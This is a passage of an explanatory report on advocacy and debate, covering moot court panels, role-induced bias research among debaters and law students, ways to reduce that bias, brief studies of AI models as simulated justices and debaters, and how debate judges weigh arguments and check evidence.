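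The panel needs people who disagree with the advocate. Nina Pillard, preparing for a case she expected to be difficult, asked for a leading conservative thinker on her panel and used his questions to learn which arguments might persuade the justices whose votes she needed. Panellists can also follow up on a weak answer for longer than a justice can, because at the Court another justice is usually waiting to speak. An advocate may need several attempts to turn a poor answer into a good one that is short enough to use. Others discover that a series of friendly questions can lead them through answers that each seem harmless until the last one concedes the case.

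Advocates value these sessions, and several told the Institute that the moot was harder than the hearing. Their comments show that they felt better prepared, but not that they won more often. Now that the programme covers every case, few unrehearsed advocates are left to compare them with.

Most lawyers can't assemble a panel like Georgetown's. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could ask the questions instead. Each model received the facts of a real Supreme Court case, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. It then had to write what that justice would say. The test covered 62 cases from 2024 and five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some versions could also search the case files and look up the justice's past votes.

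Many of the questions were convincing. When raters compared pairs of remarks without being told to favour either source, the best version won about 56 per cent of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and the justices' real remarks won 41 per cent. These results don't show that the models were better than the justices, because real remarks include dull procedural ones and none of the raters had argued before an appeal court.

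The models were also fairly good at anticipating the issues that the justices raised. Over repeated runs, five of the eight versions touched on more than 60 per cent of them, though even the best fully covered only 41 per cent. The strongest models caught most of the logical errors the researchers planted in advocates' answers, but often missed errors involving numbers or unrepresentative samples. They also kept asking the same few kinds of question, while the justices varied theirs.

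The models did worst when an advocate behaved absurdly. In one test the advocate abandoned the client and argued for the other side, and the models objected less than 10 per cent of the time. Yet their questions were, on average, more hostile in tone than the justices'. A student practising with such a model could feel rigorously tested without learning that their last answer had conceded the case. All five models were well behind the best available by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether practising with the models improved anyone's advocacy.

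### Kozinski's complaint

Student moot courts have a different problem because they are scored. In a 1997 essay, "In Praise of Moot Court—Not!", Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeal judge, called a moot "a minuet that resembles very little the process of deciding real cases" (quoted in Kritchevsky, *Judging*, 2006). The judges ask questions to test the students' skill, whether or not the answers would help decide the case, and the students try to impress them with glib replies. Kozinski thought this rewarded show-offs over persuasive lawyers.

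He also objected to making students argue both sides. A student who will soon have to defeat her own argument can't risk committing to it, he wrote, so she never forms the bond with a client that good advocacy depends on. He proposed that teams choose a side and keep it.

Michael Hernandez, a law professor, replied the following year. In a passage that Dickerson quotes, he says that students who argue both sides learn to anticipate objections and to frame their own points to weaken the other side's. They also keep some professional distance from the client's position, which Hernandez considered an advantage in an advocate and Kozinski considered a fault. Both could be right about different lawyers. A lawyer who cares deeply about a client may work harder on the case, but may also overlook the argument that will defeat it.

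This doesn't answer the complaint about scoring, which Hernandez partly accepted. He admitted that some moot court judging was "atrocious" and wanted judges to assess the substance of what students said. Kritchevsky, who coached moot court teams, agrees that judging is the weak point. She cites another writer's example of an argument that won in a real court just by pointing to a controlling precedent but would have done badly in a moot. Better judges would help, but a judge who doesn't have to decide the case has less reason to ask the question that would decide it. Georgetown's panels don't decide cases either, but they don't score the advocate, and they try to predict what the real judges will ask.

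### Methods that depend on what the listener doesn't know

Many of these methods would help any listener, including an expert. A specialist in European migration can still benefit when the two sides state what they agree on, explain how a cause leads to its effect, answer the best objection and compare the arguments that remain.

Other methods, such as selective quotation, work only while the listener knows less than the advocate. Suppose a report finds that immigration slightly lowered the pay of the poorest workers at first and raised it after five years. A debater who reads out only the first finding quotes accurately but misleads anyone who hasn't read the report. Unexplained jargon can have a similar effect, and the WUDC manual tells judges to discount it.

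Favourable framing is harder to classify. The manual advises debaters to say that a policy will push some of the poorest people into life-threatening poverty, rather than that it will cause "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups". The second wording is less clear and makes it harder for a listener to see why the claim matters. But the first adds that people may die, and a listener who doesn't know the facts can't tell whether the addition is justified. The opening about steroids in Pete Rose's brief has the same weakness, since it would do little to sway a judge who knew how the Hall of Fame had applied its rule.

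An advocate who raises a damaging precedent and answers it gives the judge useful information, whatever the motive. But if the advocate has no answer, staying silent helps their case only if neither the judge nor the opponent finds the precedent.

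## What does arguing an assigned side do to the advocate's own judgement?

People who argue for an assigned side tend to become more convinced of it, a shift known as role-induced bias. This bias can harm people who rely on the advocate. A lawyer who overrates a case may advise a client to reject a good settlement, and an advocate who has come to believe a doubtful claim will repeat it in good faith.

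Practising lawyers overrate their cases. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* describes a study in which civil and criminal lawyers named the least they hoped to achieve in a current case and estimated their chance of achieving it. Those who put the chance at 86 per cent or more succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. Lawyers with more years of experience predicted results no better. But the lawyers may have accepted these cases because they already thought they would win, so representing the client may not have caused their overconfidence.

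Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a coin toss decides who argues for each party in a lawsuit, and afterwards one group gives the claimant a 60 per cent chance of winning while the other says 40 per cent. The two estimates can't both be right, and the groups differ only in the side they were assigned, so researchers can detect the bias without knowing who ought to win.

### Debaters at tournaments

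British Parliamentary tournaments assign sides at random, so Schwardmann and colleagues only had to add short surveys. At four tournaments between 2019 and 2021, two of them online, they questioned 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions. Debaters answered once after their fifteen minutes of preparation and again after the debate, before they heard the result.

Debaters estimated how likely it was that factual statements favouring one side were true. For the motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Debaters also estimated the chance that Government teams would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion. Because this question excluded their own room, their opinion of their own skill did not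 affect the answer. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group more inclined to believe facts that suited its side. Their forecasts for the other rooms differed by 6 points. Their charity donations hardly differed before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards.

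These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation for the beliefs and the forecasts. If a neutral person thought a statement 54 per cent likely to be true, a typical pair of opponents might say 58 and 51. Still, the gap in factual beliefs between opponents was larger than the 4.6-point gap between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't. Political views influenced the donations more than the assigned side did.

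Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 21 per cent as large as in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers pick topics likely to produce a strong bias, and that journals favour large effects. In 2019, two other economists repeated a well-known laboratory study and found an effect about half as large as the original. In the debates, the effect also varied a lot between motions. On free movement, the gap in factual beliefs was well above average, but the two sides' forecasts for other rooms barely differed.

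Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the bias. After the debate the gap was 5 points for factual beliefs and 8 for the forecasts, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters could name more arguments for their opponents' side than before, so they had been listening. The debate also reduced the political gap in factual beliefs, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues think the political gap shrank because many people had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics, while the bias toward the assigned side lasted because the debate kept reinforcing it.

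Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a gap of about 4 points in their factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the others, but their forecasts were just as biased. The judges at the online tournaments, mostly experienced debaters, predicted the bias and somewhat overestimated it, so knowing that debaters in general have this bias evidently does not protect a debater from it.

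### Law students and lawyers

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students after moot court competitions at four American law schools. Organisers try to choose evenly balanced problems for these competitions, yet students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured their assigned side. The typical student had worked on the case for more than 30 hours, far longer than debaters spend on a case.

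This bias can arise in far less than 30 hours, however. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading law schools. In groups of three, they argued *United States v. Newman*, a real case about when it is a crime to trade on a tip from inside a company. One student represented the government (the petitioner), another represented the defendant, and the third played a Supreme Court justice. Most classes had 15 to 30 minutes to read a short summary, then ten minutes for the argument. Students then predicted who would win in the real Court.

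Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had represented the defendant and 40 per cent of the "justices". The gap between the two sides was about the same in one class that learned its roles five days in advance instead of half an hour. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70 per cent of students were unaffected and the rest predicted that their own side would win.

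Before making their prediction, half the students in the last two classes were reminded that they had been advocates and told to answer now as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among advocates who saw the reminder and 31 among those who had the same short preparation but no reminder. Spamann can fairly conclude that the reminder did not cure the bias, but only 51 advocates saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

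In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) ran ten experiments with 3,104 people to test whether people can prevent the bias by trying. In the first, participants read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement, and learned for certain either that he was guilty or that he was innocent. They were then randomly assigned to prosecute or defend him in a simple computer game. Defenders would score points by pressing a key whenever the word "guilty" appeared under his photograph, and prosecutors by doing the same with "innocent".

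Nothing in this game is a reason to revise one's opinion of Harrison, but participants' roles still affected how they judged him. They read about good and bad things he had once done, such as helping an old woman with her shopping or stealing a bicycle, and said which acts reflected his true self. Defenders thought 77 per cent of the good acts and 33 per cent of the bad ones did, compared with 48 and 69 per cent for prosecutors.

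Melnikoff and Strohminger report that the bias persisted in other experiments, both among professional lawyers and when people stood to gain from being accurate. In one experiment, they warned participants that their role might distort their opinions and told them that they could win only by judging Harrison accurately. In two others, lawyers imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing. One of these gave the lawyers a chance to win $200 if they correctly guessed whether the employee had stolen trade secrets.

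They conclude that the bias is automatic, meaning people can't switch it off at will. That seems right for the measures they used, but many of those were opinions about character, which people have little evidence to judge. The lawyers also had only an imaginary client and a few paragraphs of facts, whereas a real lawyer has months to discover that a client is lying.

### Where the bias comes from

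The simplest explanation is that advocates look for arguments on their own side and then forget that they looked on only one side. A debater who has found four arguments for regretting free movement and two against may conclude that the case for regret is stronger, when she only spent longer looking for arguments in its favour. Debaters in the tournament study thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44 per cent of the bias in the forecasts but only 14 per cent of the bias in factual beliefs. These estimates are uncertain, because already being convinced of a side may lead a debater to find more arguments for it.

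A one-sided search also can't explain a bias that appears before the search begins. In one of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments, participants expected to write an advertisement for or against another player in an election game. The researchers asked them about that player's character before they wrote anything. Some may have already started thinking of slogans, but they had little time to build a case.

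Another explanation is that advocates want to believe their own side. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers have argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because someone who believes a claim has no nervousness to hide. If so, people should deceive themselves less when being wrong costs them more money. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this at the online tournaments by offering €50 instead of €5 for some accurate answers. The larger prize made no difference to the bias in factual beliefs. The bias in forecasts fell from about 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance.

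This is weaker evidence against wishful belief than it first appears. The prize depended partly on luck, and debaters were only slightly less likely to win it than judges who answered the same questions. The bias therefore cost a debater, on average, about 19 cents when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. A student who had travelled across Europe to win a tournament might not notice that loss, or might well accept it.

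Some psychologists instead blame people's preference for a coherent story. People judging a complicated case seem to adjust their view of each piece of evidence until most of it points the same way. Many of the laboratory studies use a real lawsuit in which a car hit a motorcycle from behind at a junction with poor visibility. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, and the rider waited months to see a doctor. An advocate for the rider may decide that drink caused the crash, and then start to think that the poor visibility mattered less and the rider's delay was natural. The drinking has no bearing on the delay, but the rider now seems more believable in general.

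If this explanation is right, it should matter whether people learn their role before or after reading about the case. Babcock and colleagues found in 1995 that people assigned to opposite sides of the motorcycle case disagreed much more if they learned their roles before reading the file. Those who read it first had apparently formed a view that the role did not fully overturn. But Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants also read about Harrison before getting their roles, so reading first does not fully protect people's judgement.

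The coherence account also explains why the bias outlasts the contest. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner asked students to sketch the arguments for one side of a criminal case and then predict the verdict. The students stayed biased after leaving the role, when they no longer had a motive to favour that side. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that offering the students €100 for accuracy did not reduce the bias. At the online debating tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent of its post-debate size the next day, even though debaters had since argued about something else. Spamann thinks such persistence supports coherence over motive as the explanation. However, a wish to win could create a belief that persists after the wish has gone.

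All three explanations are probably partly right. Advocates who want to win may form a first impression that favours their side, then find reasons for it as they search for arguments, and then see the remaining doubts as smaller because they prefer a coherent story.

### What reduces it

Asking advocates to write down the weaknesses of their own case has worked better than telling them to be fair. In 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, who then negotiated a settlement in pairs. Among students who made no list, those on the rider's side predicted an award more than $20,000 higher than those on the driver's side did. The difference was under $5,000 among students who first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Listing weaknesses also helped pairs settle. Only 4 per cent of the pairs who did so failed to reach agreement within half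 an hour, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

Besides asking for a list, these instructions explained the bias and mentioned that claimants' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. A student could have corrected for that gap without thinking any harder about the case.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the test with 468 students from twelve American law schools, after removing a sentence they considered too suggestive from the instructions. Their students, acting as lawyers rather than as the parties, predicted what the judge would award and said what settlement would be fair regardless of the award. The table gives the average answer on the rider's side minus the average on the driver's side. For comparison, the "correct" award in the exercise was $45,840.

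| Question | Without listing weaknesses | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What will the judge award? | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| What would be a fair settlement? | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from predictions, where it was already fairly small, but barely changed it in judgements of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that listing weaknesses helps with questions of fact or prediction, and that people need to imagine the opponent's point of view to become fairer. They did not test this. A lawyer who has listed the weaknesses may therefore predict the judge's decision well and still turn down a reasonable settlement because it feels unjust.

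Students who disliked ambiguity and preferred definite answers, as measured by a questionnaire, were more biased than others. Making the list seemed to help them about as much as it helped the others.

It is less clear that the method works outside the classroom. In the study of practising lawyers' forecasts, it did not reduce their overconfidence about real cases. The researchers suggested that lawyers are more invested in real cases. Experienced litigators may also have already considered the weaknesses, and so gain little from writing them down.

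Mark Schweizer tried a different method in 2018, which Spamann describes. Participants estimated separately the probabilities that go into a Bayesian calculation, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, and then saw the result. Suppose that before hearing about a fingerprint you think a suspect is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. You estimate that the police would find such a print 80 per cent of the time if he were guilty and 20 per cent if he were innocent. The probability of guilt is then

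(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

A prosecutor who felt almost certain might be surprised to see 63 per cent. The bias disappeared in Schweizer's experiment, perhaps because each small question leaves less room for a general feeling that one's own side is right. But his participants were not lawyers and the question was not a legal one. The method is also harder to apply to a disputed point of law, which may not divide into separate probabilities.

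### Does believing the case make an advocate better?

If believing their side made advocates much more persuasive, assigning sides would produce worse arguments, as Mill feared. Experiments with assigned debaters would also be harder to interpret, because a debater who knows she is defending the wrong answer might lose for lack of conviction.

The tournament data provide a fairly clean test of whether conviction helps debaters, because the random draw put some on the side their beliefs favoured and others on the opposite side. Debaters whose factual beliefs already suited their side received slightly higher speaker scores, but the relationship was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and Schwardmann and colleagues call it indicative. A large advantage from conviction would probably have shown up more clearly in a study of this size.

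Eigen and Listokin found that the more overconfident moot court students were, the worse their legal writing instructors rated their advocacy. According to *Attorneys Beware* (Baratz, 2013), the students with the highest opinion of their case did significantly worse than those who thought the case was close.

These findings are compatible if mild belief helps but overconfidence hurts. A debater who believes the facts that favour their side can state them without hesitation, and with only fifteen minutes to prepare, has little time to study the other side's case. A moot court student has weeks to find the other side's best argument and will face judges who ask about it, so a student who doesn't take it seriously will do worse. This would also fit Hernandez's view that some distance from the client makes a better advocate.

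But the moot court result has another possible explanation. Weaker students may overrate their case because they don't understand the other side's arguments, and may argue badly for the same reason. If so, telling them to be less confident wouldn't improve their advocacy. Eigen and Listokin only observed the confidence that students already had. To test whether overconfidence itself makes students argue worse, researchers would have to change how confident they are, perhaps by making some of them list the weaknesses in their case, and then compare their performances.

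In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and treated an answer as a model's prior belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. The models debated each other on 145 questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their original answer.

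Carro and colleagues then had a different model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments that the same debater had made for each side. It usually preferred the arguments that went against the debater's prior belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. So the models seem to have argued better for the side they lost on more often. Carro and colleagues suggest this could be because lying takes more effort, which can lead people to tell more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this psychology transfers neatly to AI.

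The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Language models have similar training, so a debater's usual answer was probably often the one the judge already favoured. The debater would then win more often with that answer, and have to argue harder for the other side, even if its own belief made no difference. The experiment had no questions with known answers and no human judges, so it can't rule this out and is weak evidence that debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they argue.

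The three studies provide little evidence that advocates need to believe what they argue. Random assignment probably makes a debater slightly less persuasive, but nobody has measured how large the effect is for someone who knows for certain that her answer is false.

### What debate training does for reasoning

Teachers have long defended debate as training in thinking, and there is reasonable evidence that it works. A 1999 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues found that students who took public speaking or argumentation courses improved on tests of critical thinking, and that students in competitive speech and debate improved most. However, many of the underlying studies compared students who had chosen to compete with students who hadn't, and some of the competitors gave prepared speeches instead of debating.

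Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned later studied policy debate in Boston's public schools, mostly among students from poorer families. They compared each student's results before and after joining, so that lasting differences between debaters and other students would not distort the estimate. Joining raised English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, roughly two-thirds of what a ninth-grader normally learns in a year. The gains were larger on questions that required analysis, and the weakest students benefited most. Debaters were also more likely to finish school and go on to college. These results might still exaggerate the effect of debate if students tended to join just as they became more serious about school.

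These results don't show whether arguing both sides matters. Policy debaters also read difficult articles, practise with a coach and spend weekends with ambitious classmates, any of which could raise an English score. A direct test would randomly assign some teams to keep one side for the whole season, as some tournaments in the 1950s allowed, and others to switch. It could also measure beliefs about the resolution to see whether arguing the second side undoes the bias from the first. Steiner and Panetta's claim that students who never switch come to identify with their side fits the experiments on role-induced bias, but participants in those experiments didn't then argue the opposite side of the same question.

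Better reasoning would not necessarily make students less biased either. In a reading test, students analyse somebody else's argument and have no side to defend. The experienced debaters in the tournament study were presumably very good at that kind of analysis, but they still overestimated how often teams on their own side would win in the other rooms.

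## How do debate judges keep rhetoric from deciding the round?

Debaters make poor judges of their own rounds because their assigned side biases them and, as WUDC points out, they miss parts of the debate while they confer and write their speeches. Somebody else has to decide, and a fluent speaker may persuade that person with a bad argument.

Debate judges have a routine for keeping rhetoric from deciding the round. The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) set out its version in a manual first compiled for the 2015 championship. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championship in Sofia, so some details of the original may have changed.

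### From notes to a decision

Judges take notes on a flow, a sheet with one column for each speech. They write each argument in the column for the speech that introduced it, and any answers beside it in later columns. Each row then shows what happened to an argument, and a gap means nobody answered it. Without a flow, a judge may favour whatever they heard last. One of WUDC's examples of bad judging is a panel that prefers the closing teams because their arguments "really stuck with us".

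After the last speech, the judge works out which of each side's arguments the other side answered. An answer counts even if the speaker never calls it a rebuttal. Some claims don't need an answer. If a team that wants to legalise drugs says only that some drugs are less harmful than others, its opponents can agree and move on, because the team hasn't given a reason to legalise anything. Even if the judge sees how to turn the remark into a good argument, they must not do so for the team.

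Judges also have to set aside their own opinions and expertise and decide as the ordinary intelligent voter would. WUDC's hypothetical voter is wiser than the name suggests and isn't taken in by sophistry, so a judge can't reward a rabble-rousing speech on the grounds that the voter would have fallen for it. The voter also comes from no particular country. A speaker who mentions the Laffer curve, an economic theory about tax rates and revenue, has to explain it, and even a judge who is an economist should give no credit for the name alone.

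The voter standard stops a judge's expertise from deciding the round, but it also lets some errors through. The imaginary voter rejects claims that plainly contradict common knowledge. But suppose a speaker misreports the result of a vaccine trial, and one of the judges is a doctor who knows the trial. Few newspaper readers would notice the mistake, so the doctor has to let it stand unless the other team objects.

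Judges ignore new arguments in the Opposition's final speech, because nobody speaks after it. The speaker may still rebut, defend earlier arguments and add examples. In the debate on free movement in the EU, the last Opposition speaker could name another country that had always recruited foreign doctors, but couldn't mention for the first time that young migrants help to pay for pensions. The line between a new rebuttal and a new argument is often unclear, so WUDC suggests asking whether the point raises an issue that the other side has had little chance to address. Judges don't otherwise penalize a speaker who breaks the rule.

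The judge then weighs the remaining arguments by how well each team supported them and how much they matter to what the team had to prove. WUDC doesn't treat style as a separate merit, so a clear, forceful sentence helps a team only if it conveys a reason. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), an international competition for school teams, uses the same imaginary voter, but its judges give 40 per cent of the marks for content, 40 per cent for style and 20 per cent for strategy. If one speaker gets 29 for content and 28 for style, and another gets 27 and 31, the second scores higher despite weaker content, provided their strategy marks are equal. WSDC judges therefore try to limit how much rhetoric counts, not to exclude it.

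Important rounds usually have a panel of judges. At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), the chair asks the other judges for provisional rankings, and the panel then has about fifteen minutes to agree. If it can't, it votes. Judges may not bargain over teams' places in the ranking so that everyone gets part of what they wanted. But at the World Schools Debating Championships, the three judges on a panel decide independently (WSDC 2021), and the National Speech & Debate Association tells judges at its district tournaments not to confer. Discussion helps a judge who missed an answer, but a persuasive judge can also use it to talk the others out of a correct view.

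At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), the chair explains the ranking to the teams, except in the last few preliminary rounds, when judges hold back the results until later. The chair has to compare the teams in pairs and name the arguments that separated them; saying that one team "really brought the case home" isn't enough. Judges who expect to give reasons probably take better notes, but they can still decide on instinct and find reasons afterwards. WUDC warns against this and considers it especially likely when the whole panel agrees from the start.

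### One flow, two decisions

An unanswered argument counts for the side that made it, a rule debaters call the burden of rejoinder. Judges disagree about how much a bad argument should count when it goes unanswered.

Here is a simplified flow of a debate between two teams on the motion regretting free movement.

| Argument | Reply | Answer to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Government: poorer countries lost doctors they had trained | Rich countries would have recruited those doctors anyway | Exams and visas would have kept some at home |
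| Opposition: migrants earned far more abroad | Many would have got work permits without free movement | Germany and Austria restricted eastern European workers for as long as EU rules let them |
| Government: anger about migration will bring nationalists to power, who will start a European war that kills millions | None | None needed |

Suppose the judge thinks the argument about doctors ended roughly even and the Opposition won the one about earnings. If the judge treats unanswered claims as conceded, the Opposition has accepted that free movement will lead to a war. Higher pay for builders can't outweigh millions of deaths, so the Government wins, even if the judge finds the prediction absurd.

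A judge following WUDC's guidance would probably give the round to the Opposition. WUDC doesn't let judges completely disregard an unanswered argument, however implausible. But the argument keeps only the force it had when the speaker made it, and the Government never explained why nationalist governments would fight each other. WUDC says a well-reasoned argument should beat an unanswered one that depends on more unsupported assumptions. The Opposition could reasonably ignore the war if the Government mentioned it only in passing, but WUDC would expect a reply if the Government built its whole case on it.

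Discounting the argument a little might not change the result. If the judge gives the war a 1 per cent chance and expects it to kill ten million people, the expected toll is still 100,000 deaths, far more than anyone would attribute to a shortage of doctors. To vote for the Opposition, the judge has to decide that a bare assertion doesn't establish even a 1 per cent chance.

Judges have good reasons to consider only the arguments the teams made. WUDC's concern is that the result would otherwise depend on who was judging. A judge who corrects a team may also be wrong, and the team can't answer an objection that it hears only after the round. Debaters also have more reason to listen to each other if they know the judge won't rebut the other side for them.

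Alfred Snider, a coach who thought of debate as a game, took this idea further than most, writing in 1982 that "what is really happening IS what is happening in the debate." Frank, in *The Pedagogy and Politics of Solipsism*, objects that this cuts debate off from the world it is meant to be about. He quotes another coach, Brent Farrand, who was bothered by the "factual errors and conceptual inconsistencies which pass unchallenged" in urban debate leagues, though not by the fast speaking. Frank doesn't count these errors, and he blames Snider's theory for a great deal, including the loss of academic jobs in debate. But he is right that students can become very good at winning with claims like the one about the war without finding out whether those claims are true.

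Treating an unanswered argument as conceded is harsh but fair in a tournament, since both teams know the rule. It is a poor rule for anyone who has to act on the answer, because an argument can be wrong even if the other side forgot to reply to it.

Judges who are allowed to discount implausible claims may discount some that are true. In the early 1980s, most doctors would have found it implausible that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A judge would have been wrong to discount the idea because it sounded strange, and might have been persuaded by asking what evidence supported it. WUDC's emphasis on reasons encourages judges to ask that question, but WUDC also lets them mark down claims that simply seem unbelievable.

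### Checking quotations

Policy debaters read out published evidence, so a judge needs some protection against false or altered quotations. The National Speech & Debate Association leaves most of the checking to the opponent, who can ask to see the source, which for a printed work can mean the quoted page and the pages on either side. Debaters must name the author and year aloud and have a full written citation ready, including the title, page numbers and the author's qualifications where the source provides them. Debaters who paraphrase must meet the same standard. Private letters or messages from an author aren't allowed as evidence, since nobody else could check them.

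The association also lets debaters skip words when reading aloud, but the written text must include the skipped words and clearly mark which parts they read. It doesn't let them replace words with ellipses unless the original did.

The penalties depend on the offence:

| Offence | Example | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Deleting "not" from "free movement did not lower wages" | Loss of the round and disqualification from the tournament |
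| Non-existent evidence | Citing a report that the debater can't produce | The same, though producing it soon afterwards may avoid disqualification |
| Clipping | Claiming to have read a whole marked passage after skipping some of it | Loss of the round |
| Straw argument | Presenting a view that the author describes only to reject it as the author's own | Loss of the round |
| Faulty citation | Leaving out the year | Up to the judge, who may ignore the evidence or do nothing |

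A debater can formally accuse the other team of distorting evidence, citing evidence that doesn't exist, or clipping. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence. The accused team loses if the accusation is correct, and otherwise the accuser loses. This discourages accusations made to disrupt an opponent, but it must also discourage some honest ones, because a debater who is 60 per cent sure of having heard clipping may not want to risk losing the round. The debater can still question the evidence informally in a speech.

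These rules work better against altered quotations than selective ones. Without changing a word, a debater can quote a report's finding that immigration lowered pay at first and leave out its finding that pay later rose. If the later finding is on the next page, an opponent who asks for the source can read it to the judge. But the opponent has only eight minutes of preparation time for the whole round and may have a dozen other quotations to check.

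Many policy teams also post the arguments and citations they have used on a shared website, so later opponents can look up the sources before the round. The association's evidence rules don't require this, but they accept evidence from public collections such as the Open Evidence Project. Posting cases should reduce wins that come from surprise, but it helps less against a new case, which a team can keep secret until first using it.

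### Winning by speed

The burden of rejoinder gives debaters a reason to talk fast. Many policy debaters speak at more than 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation, which they call "spreading". Suppose each argument takes 200 words to make and 200 to answer. In eight minutes, a team speaking at 300 words a minute can make twelve arguments, but an opponent speaking at 150 can answer only six. A judge who treats silence as concession then has to accept the other six.

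The order of speeches makes this worse for the affirmative team. In the middle of a policy round, the negative team speaks for thirteen minutes, interrupted only by cross-examination, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer. If the affirmative answers seven arguments and misses an eighth, the negative can drop the seven and spend its last speech on the eighth. The affirmative gives the final speech, but by then it is late to answer an argument it ignored earlier.

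Fast debaters would say they fit more analysis into the time. That is a fair defence if both teams and the judge can follow, and if the extra arguments are good. But speed rewards arguments that are quick to make and slow to refute, such as a one-sentence prediction of war. Few people can judge a fast round, because a parent or a newspaper reader wouldn't understand much of it.

WUDC's judging rules give speakers little reason to rush. Judges can't credit an argument they didn't understand, and they can give a weak unanswered argument very little weight. The second rule probably matters more, because under the first alone, a fast but clear speaker could still win with six bad arguments that the other side had no time to answer.

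### Playing to the judge

Debaters also adapt to the theory of debate they think a particular judge holds. According to Frank, Snider observed that students "use whatever paradigm they need to get the job done".

American debate judges often publish their preferences. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of such statements, one judge promises to write down speeches almost word for word and asks debaters to read key statements slowly and twice. Another says that in a format meant for newer debaters, they will give more weight to delivery and rely less on the flow (the judge's notes of the arguments). Publishing these preferences is fairer than leaving teams to learn them by rumour. But it doesn't make judges more consistent with one another, so the same speech may win in front of one judge and lose in front of another.

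Some organisers have tried to make debaters speak to outsiders instead. Under the Reagan Foundation's *Competitor Expectations*, judges take the role of the average American voter and lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology. This is a simple way to stop a team from winning with jargon only insiders understand. But a misleading argument can be free of jargon, and a real average voter, unlike WUDC's imaginary one, may well fall for it.

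### Do judges agree?

WUDC (2021) introduced a training programme for judges by saying that some topics essential to judging "suffer from lack of consistency". The organisers evidently saw a problem, but their statement doesn't show how large it was.

Measuring agreement between judges takes some care, because four teams can finish in 24 different orders. Two judges who ranked them at random would choose the same order only about 4 per cent of the time. Counting every difference in the order as complete disagreement would be misleading, since two judges who differ only about second and third place still agree on five of the six pairs of teams. The best time to compare their rankings is before they discuss the debate, because the discussion may produce a consensus that hides an earlier split.

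Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a careful review of a round would favour one team, and each of three judges independently picks that team 70 per cent of the time. A majority will pick it about 78 per cent of the time. But if all three judges prefer confident speakers, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more judges like them won't correct it.

The random draw at British Parliamentary tournaments makes it fairly easy to test whether speaking order matters. Teams get three points for coming first, two for second, one for third and none for last, so each position should average 1.5 points if order makes no difference. An average of 1.4 for Opening Government over 100 rooms could easily be chance, but over 1,000 rooms it probably wouldn't be. Even then, it wouldn't show that judges were biased, since Opening Government might have the harder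 job. The motion can also favour one side, and WUDC warns motion-setters that some motions are balanced for beginners but not for experienced debaters.

In policy debate, the affirmative always speaks first and last, which makes the effect of side harder to separate from the effect of speaking order. In Public Forum, either side may speak first, but teams choose after a coin toss. If teams that choose to speak last win more often, that could be because speaking last helps or because better teams tend to choose it.

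Gender, language and reputation present a similar difficulty. If men scored higher on average than women, or native speakers higher than others, the cause might be biased judging or differences in experience or coaching. Researchers could separate these causes by having actors deliver the same speeches and randomly assigning judges to hear different versions. To test the effect of reputation, they could tell only some judges that a team had won its last tournament.

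WUDC tells judges that a strong accent isn't bad style and that they must make every effort to understand it. It also runs separate knockout rounds for teams that speak English as a second or foreign language. This gives more of those teams a chance at a title, but doesn't make the judging fairer when they meet native speakers in the earlier rounds.

To prevent favouritism, the National Speech & Debate Association requires judges to withdraw if, for example, they have coached a student's school that year or have a close personal relationship with the student. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover a judge who has only heard that one of the teams is very good.

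### Moot court

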